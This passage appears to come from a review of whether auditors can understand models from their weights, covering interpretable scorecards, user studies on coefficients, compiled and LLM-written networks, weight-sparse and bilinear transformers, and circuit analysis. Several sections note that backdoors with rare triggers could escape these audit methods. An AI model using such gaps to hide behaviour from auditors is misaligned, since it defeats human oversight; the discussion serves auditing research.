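Rudin rejects the common objection that simple models predict less well, at least where the data consist of meaningful, structured inputs. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for a black box plus an explanation, but an additive model that predicted equally well won a prize. The argument is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or word fragment means little, so it doesn't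 give an auditor a readable substitute for a language model.

Rudin also suggests why accurate simple models might be common. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. This is a plausible conjecture, but it complicates reading coefficients, because models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different coefficients.

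### Two sets of coefficients, one set of predictions

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on their income (x1) and the wealth of their neighbourhood (x2), each measured in standard deviations from the average. Two candidate models are:

A: s = 2·x1 + 0·x2

B: s = 0·x1 + 2·x2

| Applicant | x1 | x2 | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, well off | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
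| Typical, less well off | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| High earner in a poor area | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

Suppose the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, which is exaggerated but keeps the arithmetic clear. The two scores then differ by 2·(x1 − x2), which has a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with 2 for each score. Ordinary test data will barely distinguish the models, and small chance differences in training may determine which one the bank gets.

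A coefficient gives the change in the score when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Both lists are correct in this sense. Model A doesn't use the neighbourhood, which makes a difference to the high earner in a poor area. But the coefficients don't show whether income or neighbourhood affects repayment. The zero coefficient for neighbourhood in model A also doesn't show that people from poor neighbourhoods do well under it, since it gives them low scores almost as often as model B does.

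The same problem affects additive models, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. They simulated an outcome that depended directly on three inputs, then replaced one of these with another input that had helped to generate it. The test error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, with a run-to-run variation of about 0.01, but the two models differed on which inputs mattered. Some training methods penalise such overlap between inputs, but the choice between two identical inputs is still arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour showing experts several good models instead of one, though they accept that a single stable model may be enough for predictable automated decisions. A single model may also be enough for an auditor who only wants to know what it computes, but an auditor who wants to know whether that computation is justified needs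 evidence from outside the model file.

### Predicting the output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments on whether people can use visible coefficients. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 online participants in total, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. All participants saw the same apartments, with all eight facts about each. On the ordinary apartments, the rounded predictions were identical in every version, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

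In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see two coefficients made clearly smaller errors than everyone else. Those who could see eight did worst, even worse than people who saw none, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Both results recurred in the second experiment.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found a similar limit with 1,000 participants. People either ran a supposedly readable model by hand or worked out how its prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. By comparison, one prediction from Kundu's small Atari networks takes 13,440 multiplications.

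### Noticing a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. The researchers measured how far participants' own price estimates were from the model's.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | People who saw coefficients, compared with those who didn't |
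|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | Corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | Corrected it less |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

An invented apartment has no true sale price, so the researchers had to judge what counted as a "mistake", though their judgement was reasonable. In the first two experiments, participants who saw coefficients also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

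This casts doubt on one of Rudin's arguments. Rudin expects a judge with a transparent risk score to notice that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and to allow for that. Participants with the two-input model could see that it left out bedrooms, yet they allowed for the omission less than participants who could not see how the model worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers drew attention away from the apartment itself.

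But the researchers had designed the trap by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and created an apartment with too many of them, which they say would have been harder with a black box. An auditor's work is closer to theirs than to the participants', because an auditor searches a formula for inputs on which it must go wrong. These experiments measured only how well people judge one case after another with the formula in view.

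Professionals don't necessarily find problems either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with an additive model and its curves. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a black box's prediction among the inputs. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion in an answer as finding the problem, yet participants found only 2.5 of the six on average.

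Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. But only four questioned a spike in the age plot, which the researchers had created by changing the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38. One who didn't question it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Three people noticed that the data also recorded education twice under different names, an extreme case of correlated inputs. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

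### Trusting the model appropriately

Appropriate trust means following a model when it's right and departing from it when it's wrong. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's price. Those who saw two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those with the eight-input black box. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but this didn't change what they did. In the second experiment there was no significant difference in confidence.

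The third experiment used a finer measure. It recorded how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the model's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway. Showing the model's coefficients made no significant difference to this measure either. So seeing the coefficients did not help these users judge when to trust the model.

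Kaur and colleagues followed their observations with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. Roughly half saw falsified charts, in which the names of the most and least important inputs were swapped. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention a suspicion. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. When asked what the score axis meant on the plots for single inputs, 1.9% answered accurately.

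### Training, displays and tools

A defender of readable models can argue that these results come from poor test conditions. The apartment studies tested members of the public on one linear model, and the data scientists worked with unfamiliar charts for about an hour at most. Better training, displays or tools might change the results, and some evidence supports each.

The evidence on training is mixed. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. That correlation was exploratory and had plenty of exceptions. Someone with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while someone with four years' experience saw no warning signs in falsified charts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used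 SHAP on Titanic passenger data. Novices answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly and experts 74.2%, with similar confidence. The groups were so small that the gap could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that experts do better. The researchers had also discarded an earlier round of recruits, most of whom knew less than their test scores implied and were using generative AI during the study, a problem the older experiments didn't have.

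Displays seem to matter. People who used the additive model in the 2020 survey read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and with less effort. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people received instructions on reading plots of an input's effect under different conditions, then used the plots. They answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. But the tasks covered what an input contributes and how a prediction would change, so a good score doesn't show that people would spot a flaw.

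The apartment study is still the best evidence that people can get better at catching mistakes. In that study, a warning removed the disadvantage of seeing coefficients. The disadvantage also didn't appear in the third experiment, where people committed to their own estimate first, but the experiment didn't isolate that step as the cause. Both steps are easy to add to an audit procedure, though the warning depended on someone already knowing which apartments were odd.

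A language model might supply such warnings. Liu and Yang cite earlier work in which language models read additive models and flagged effects that contradicted prior knowledge, but that work did not test whether the effects were real. Such a test matters because a strange coefficient can be harmless. In the eight-input apartment model, the negative coefficient for the total number of rooms looks like an error, but it only compensates for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms.

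*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) sets a stricter task, though the language model mostly can't inspect the inside of the models it audits. For each surprising relationship, the language model must state the direction and the probability that the relationship will also hold in patients who join a trial later, so new data can prove the claim wrong. Experimenters could ask people who read coefficients to do the same.

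## Networks built or trained to have readable weights

Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with readable models is of little use for language, because simple readable models such as scorecards cannot write paragraphs. Some researchers instead make neural networks easier to read by generating the weights from a program, forcing most of them to zero during training, or choosing layers whose arithmetic is simpler to analyze. The value of these methods for an audit depends partly on whether anyone could require them for a large deployed model. If not, a readable network might still be useful as a copy of an ordinary one, but only if the two work in the same way.

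### Weights compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into the weights of a transformer instead of instructions for a processor. The programs use RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. Some RASP instructions change the value at each position separately, and the compiler turns these into MLP layers. Others select positions and average their values, and these become attention heads.

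One example program computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, an MLP layer marks the positions 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The compiled transformer carries 14 numbers per position from layer to layer, each in its own channel. Twelve channels hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the share.

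Every variable keeps its own channels throughout the network, so there is no superposition, and anyone with the list of channels can read the weights. This design requires many channels. When Lindner and colleagues trained compiled models to work with fewer, the models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. They built the compiler to give interpretability researchers test models with known answers, and they claim only that training could in principle produce such weights.

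### A Breakout network turned back into code

By 2026, language models could do the compiling themselves. In a single reply, without tools, Astra wrote a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network takes in 600 numbers (six 10 × 10 maps of the board, each for a different type of object), passes them through two layers of 32 units and outputs six scores. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in the first layer.

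Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute then gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the game's source code, and asked each model separately to write a Python program equivalent to the network. They told the models not to run the network but did not technically prevent it. Another AI agent later checked that neither model had run it. Both models finished within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and the network and both programs each averaged 502.9 points across 1,000 games.

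The two models also gave matching explanations of how the network plays. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and four predict where it will land. The second layer then moves the paddle to that spot. Neither model found any connection from the brick inputs. An auditor could confirm this by checking in the file that every weight leaving those inputs is zero, which would mean the bricks cannot affect the move.

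The readers appear to have worked from the weights rather than writing a good Breakout program that happened to match. When they decompiled networks built by weaker models, which scored 14 points and 1 point, they reproduced those networks' mistakes in every state tested. They also reproduced Astra's network without being told what the game was.

This is about as good as weight reading gets, but the network was an unusually easy one to read. Goworek and colleagues compare the written networks with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

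| Network | Non-zero weights | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

In Astra's network, the weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so a small change in the first layer's output switches a second-layer unit fully on or off. A reader can translate such a unit into an "if" statement. In the trained network, a unit's value is the sum of many small contributions and may not correspond to any "if" statement. Even Opus 5.5's network was less clear-cut than Astra's. Its decision units have weights of ±3, and the readers could translate it exactly only for boards that can occur in a real game.

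Breakout also has a short winning strategy, unlike most tasks that people train networks for. To test whether this mattered, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again with no tools and no access to the images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and ordinary training of the same architecture gives 96.7%. Astra did equally well when asked for a network that reads digits turned on their side, so it wasn't recalling a network from memory. It had rough information about what digits look like but couldn't turn that into precise enough rules.

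The digit test only measures how well weights can be written, so it doesn't prove that trained digit classifiers are unreadable. But it suggests that much of what training adds is hard to state as a program, so a reader who tries to recover a program from trained weights may be looking for one that isn't there. This problem also means that compilation can't be a requirement for large language models, because nobody has the program to compile. If a developer did have it, an auditor would do better to read the program than the weights. Astra's Python program for Breakout scored 696, against an average of 457 for its networks.

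### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction of weights they kept over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many of them.

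To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. They froze all other parts at their average activity, a form of ablation (disabling part of a model to see what changes). Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with nearly all weights non-zero) that predicted code equally well.

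One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections.

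Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This mechanism makes a failure predictable. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.01 in 200, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues tested the full model and found that it did get long nested lists wrong. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

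This finding is useful to an auditor because it predicts behaviour on inputs nobody had tried. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also had examples of the task to start from. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing which task to look for. They are more optimistic about the quotation-mark circuit, whose main parts have 41 connections in total.

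The circuits may also be incomplete. Disabling a circuit's parts badly damages performance on the task, which shows that the model needs them. But holding the other parts at their average values is a mild test of whether those parts matter. A stricter test would let them take any value they have in normal use, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it.

The loss in capability is large. For a model of a given size, more zeros mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider without adding non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both in training and in use. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of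 a dense model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. This is partly because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Better software could reduce the gap, but they don't expect it to close. They consider the method infeasible for frontier models, so a regulator could hardly require it.

The researchers have also tried to make a sparse copy of an existing dense model. They train the copy together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. The training rewards the pair for predicting well even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In a test with four-layer models, they found a channel in the copy that represents the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string with double marks, changed that channel as if the marks were single, and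 translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

So the copy can help locate information in the dense model, but the dense model may not compute that information with the same few connections. Two successful edits in tiny models are weak evidence either way. The bridges are also trained on ordinary text, so if the dense model had a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in that text, training would not force the copy to reproduce it. Gao and colleagues suggest training future copies on a narrow but important set of cases, such as deception or refusals, which would take less compute. An auditor would have difficulty knowing which cases to include.

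### One description per weight

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things on other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked on which inputs a single weight matters.

One procedure sets a single weight to zero, runs text through the model and measures how much the next-token probabilities change at each position. It then shows a language model the positions responsible for 90% of the change, with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model writes 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. One function tests whether the current word is "import" or "from".

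To score a description, the procedure switches the weight on only where the description holds, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.0004. If the increase is 0.00004 when the weight is on only where the description holds, those positions recover 90% of the effect. If the increase is 0.00038 when the weight is on only at the other positions, they recover 5%. The score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.75. A description also has to be false for at least half of all positions, because otherwise "always" would get a perfect score for every weight.

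The researchers then rescored the best description on text that the language model hadn't seen. In the strictest version, they used ten separate samples and required the average score to be reliably high. They tested the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and the small dense language model Pythia-70m. The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero MLP weights that passed.

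| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights in sparse models have a single short description that identifies what they are used for. That range doesn't match any column of the paper's main table, and the strict figures of 15.0% and 9.6% are safer to cite. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and training text. The sparse story model has about six times as many describable weights as the dense one. The strict test matters most for the dense models, because many of their descriptions passed only because of the sample of text used to test them.

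The pass rate also depends on which language model writes the descriptions. It varied by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher pass rates. Scores also depend on the form of the description. For one weight, which stops the model from closing a string too early, the best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. Some weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that a short Python function can't express.

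Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. This is true but not very reassuring, because the nonzero weights do all the computation. If 99% of 10,000 weights are zero, 100 remain, and at the strict rate 85 of those have no reliable description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass.

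An auditor can still use the descriptions to correct an impression from activations. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Its individual weights show that it also responds negatively to verbs of thought, such as "believed", and to some punctuation. An auditor who labelled the neuron from its strongest activations could easily miss this.

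The method is seriously limited as audit evidence. Its descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what the weight does in those cases. Because the method runs the model on ordinary text, it can also miss weights that matter only for a rare trigger. The researchers tested the descriptions only on new text from the same source, so it is unclear whether they hold for other kinds of input.

### Layers whose arithmetic can be multiplied out

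ReLU layers are hard to untangle because each unit has its own threshold. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a layer that has none:

g(x) = (W·x) ⊙ (V·x)

W and V are weight matrices. Each produces a list of hidden values from the input x, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A third matrix then combines the results into outputs. Each hidden value is the product of two weighted sums, so every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

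output = Σ q_ij · x_i · x_j

An analyst can use the weights to calculate a table of numbers q_ij, which show how strongly each pair of inputs affects the output together. In the worked score from the beginning, the penalty for x2 and x3 would be −5·x2·x3. If training had spread it over 500 hidden units that contribute −0.01 each, the analyst could add them up and find −5 for that pair. The table stays the same if the units are reordered, or if a unit's weights in W are multiplied by some number and its weights in V are divided by the same number, so two of the obstacles to reading ordinary weights don't apply to it.

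With 512 inputs, however, the table covers 131,328 different pairs. Pearce and colleagues condense it with an eigendecomposition, a standard method that rewrites the output as a sum of squares:

output = λ1·(v1·x)² + λ2·(v2·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern over the inputs, and its λ measures how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, −5·x2·x3 equals −1.25·(x2 + x3)² + 1.25·(x2 − x3)². The rewriting is exact and needs no data. If a few λ values are large and the rest are close to zero, the analyst can ignore most of the patterns.

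One example is a network with a single bilinear layer that recognises handwritten digits. The main patterns in its weights for each digit looked like the digit's strokes, and a handful per digit gave almost the same accuracy as the full set. In networks trained without added noise, some patterns concentrated on stray pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers used these patterns to design changes to the edge pixels that made the network misread digits. They designed the changes from the weights alone, without running the network.

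This is harder in a deep model. The digit network's outputs have known meanings, but a middle layer of a language model only passes numbers to the next layer. To find meaningful directions there, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. These have to be trained on activations from real text, so the analysis now depends on data. In language models of up to 335 million parameters, two patterns were enough to approximate most of the features fairly well, with correlations above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. Such approximations help in forming hypotheses about a feature, but they may be wrong for some inputs.

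An analyst also can't just multiply all the layers together. Two bilinear layers in a row give products of four inputs, and 16 give products of up to 65,536. That doesn't count the attention layers in between, which aren't bilinear.

The penalty is much smaller than for sparse training. In a six-layer language model, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the type of layer common in current models, after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually straightening the curved function in its SwiGLU layers as they continued training. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a version that had the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking.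 A gap of that size lowers the probability of the right next token by about 5% on average.

If the effect on performance were the only concern, a regulator could plausibly ask developers to use bilinear layers, though none of the work discussed here tested them at the size of a frontier model. The benefit to an auditor is less clear, because the researchers reported only the loss for the converted TinyLlama, not whether it was easier to read. If a developer deployed the converted model, the auditor would at least be examining the weights that people use. If the developer kept the original in service, the converted copy would be weaker evidence, because a rare behaviour could disappear in the conversion with little change in average loss.

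## Attempts to read ordinary trained weights directly

Most large models in use today have dense weights, so an auditor has to start by reading the matrices that training produced. Researchers have had some success with this in image classifiers and very small language models.

### Curves in an image classifier

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds to a particular angle. These neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The connection from an earlier detector to a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When both respond to the same angle, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence from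 points along it.

The researchers then built artificial curve detectors by setting every weight by hand according to this description. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial neurons respond much like the originals across a range of sizes and angles. This is good evidence for the description, because if it had left out something essential, the detectors probably wouldn't have worked. But Olah and colleagues couldn't explain many of the smaller weights, and they don't rule out that the original neurons sometimes respond to something other than curves.

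The researchers also needed to know what the neurons at both ends of a connection respond to, which they learned by running the network. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most and generated images that activated it even more. *Visualizing Weights* compares such images to the variable names an engineer makes up while reverse-engineering a compiled program. Without the images, the 25 weights in a grid have no obvious meaning.

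Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several different things, so no single name describes them. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition is a likely cause. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its value doesn't show which of these the network needs.

### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

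A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token in its input. Each layer reads from these lists and adds its output to them. An attention head moves information from one token's list to another's using the weight matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The matrix W_E turns each token into its first list of numbers, and W_U turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

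Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these matrices are easier to read once an analyst multiplies them together. Two products describe a head:

where it looks = W_Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_E

what it copies = W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E

Each product is a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. The first gives the strength with which each earlier token attracts the head's attention, depending on the current token. The second gives the amount by which attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Changes to W_Q and W_K that cancel each other out, one of the symmetries described earlier, leave the first table the same. (A language model given raw weights later arrived at the same products by itself.)

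In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer, these tables account for all of the model's output except one term, W_U · W_E, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". An analyst can therefore read the model as a list of rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely".

An analyst can also find errors this way. Suppose a head has learned to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". The tokens it promotes depend only on the earlier token, "keep", so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" in both cases, which also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of reading notes, describes this error and a quick test for heads that copy tokens. The test checks whether the second table's eigenvalues are mostly positive,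 which means that groups of tokens raise their own scores when the head attends to them. About 10 of 12 heads passed, whereas a random matrix has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues.

Elhage and colleagues limited the study to attention-only models with at most two layers. They call their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness. Depth also makes analysis harder, because a head can use the output of heads in earlier layers. With 12 heads per layer, information can take 13 paths through one layer (one per head, plus the path that skips them all), 169 through two layers and about 10^107 through 96, the depth of GPT-3. Many of those paths are presumably negligible, but the analyst has to find out which ones.

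### Word lists and singular values

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extends the vocabulary tables to other parameters, including those in MLP layers. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Multiplying that list by the vocabulary matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens label the neuron. The same method works on changes in parameters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews, projected the weight difference onto the vocabulary, and got words that express opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to match the layers of two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

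A word list shows what a neuron would promote if its output went straight to the final scores, but not when the neuron is active or what later layers do with its output. The full list has tens of thousands of entries, and readers may also see a theme in the top few where none exists.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) doesn't need a vocabulary. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

M = σ1·u1·v1ᵀ + σ2·u2·v2ᵀ + …

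Each part detects one direction v in the input and writes one direction u to the output, with strength σ. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), earlier researchers noticed that the directions in transformer weights are often interpretable. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the strengths with what random-matrix theory predicts for an untrained matrix. In BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, some types of matrix departed substantially from the prediction, while others stayed close to it. An auditor may be able to use these departures to find where training changed a model most, but not to determine what the model learned there.

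Researchers still use SVD. *Beyond Components* uses it to look for separate computations within a single attention head or MLP layer, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* uses it to avoid training a second network to explain the first. But the directions from an SVD are always perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. In the earlier example, two neurons store three colours as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SVD of those numbers gives two directions of almost equal strength, and any other perpendicular pair would do almost as well. No two of the colours are perpendicular, so at most one can match a direction. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, SVD can't give each feature its own direction.

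### Connections that serve no purpose

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examined how far superposition misleads someone who reads weights. The Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. In the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

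The connection is a side effect of the model having too few parameters to set every connection independently. Linking every token directly to every next token takes about 16.8 million connections, but the two matrices that determine them contain only 2.1 million parameters. Each connection is the dot product of two lists of 256 numbers, one for the current token and one for the next. If training adjusts the list for "utions" to predict it better after one token, the connections to "utions" from other tokens also change. Training creates little pressure to correct a bad connection if other parts of the model reliably outweigh it.

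To deal with polysemantic neurons, the researchers replaced the 1,024 neurons of the MLP layer with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the layer with more interpretable features. They then multiplied the matrices to get every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, and added back the transcoder's errors so the result still matched the original model. This produced 331 million "virtual weights", over 100 times the number of parameters.

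They scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, it is

½ · w² · average of [s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to token j. Suppose two weights have a source that is active (s = 1) on one token in 1,000. The first has size 3 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.2 at those points, so its effectiveness is about 0.0007. The second is twice as large but leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and its effectiveness is about 0.000002, or 400 times less.

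A virtual weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. The connection from "IN" to "utions" must be harmful, because it only ever takes probability away from the right answer. Turner and colleagues count a virtual weight as interference if it is harmful or ineffective.

A weight's size did not reliably predict either score. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made obvious sense. For one that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script. Another feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. Positions also affect this feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount, so someone reading only those weights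 would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

Sorting by effectiveness worked better. It ranked "E" second among the connections from "IN", behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. In every type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. The researchers then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 before any removal.

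| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.070 lowers the probability of the right next token by about 7% on average. That is a modest drop, but the remaining 15% of connections still number about 50 million. A better filter would not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only very slightly. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require keeping about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, which is still nearly three times the model's own parameter count. Removing many weights at once could also do more damage than these one-at-a-time measurements suggest.

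Turner and colleagues conclude that the network needs different units of description, and parameter decomposition is an attempt to learn such units from the parameters. They also say that their measures don't scale well to frontier models. Calculating effectiveness took 537 million tokens of text even for this tiny model, so separating useful connections from interference requires much more than the weights file. As with the descriptions of single weights in sparse models, a backdoor connection whose trigger is missing from that text would score zero, so the filter would remove it as interference.

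### Locating a fact and editing it

Even if nobody can read a whole model, a particular fact or ability might be stored in a few identifiable parameters. Researchers often test this by editing the suspected parameters and checking whether the behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether a fact's location predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly.

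The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a method that works on activations. In one example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If copying from certain layers raises the probability to 0.47, those layers have restored about half of the lost information.

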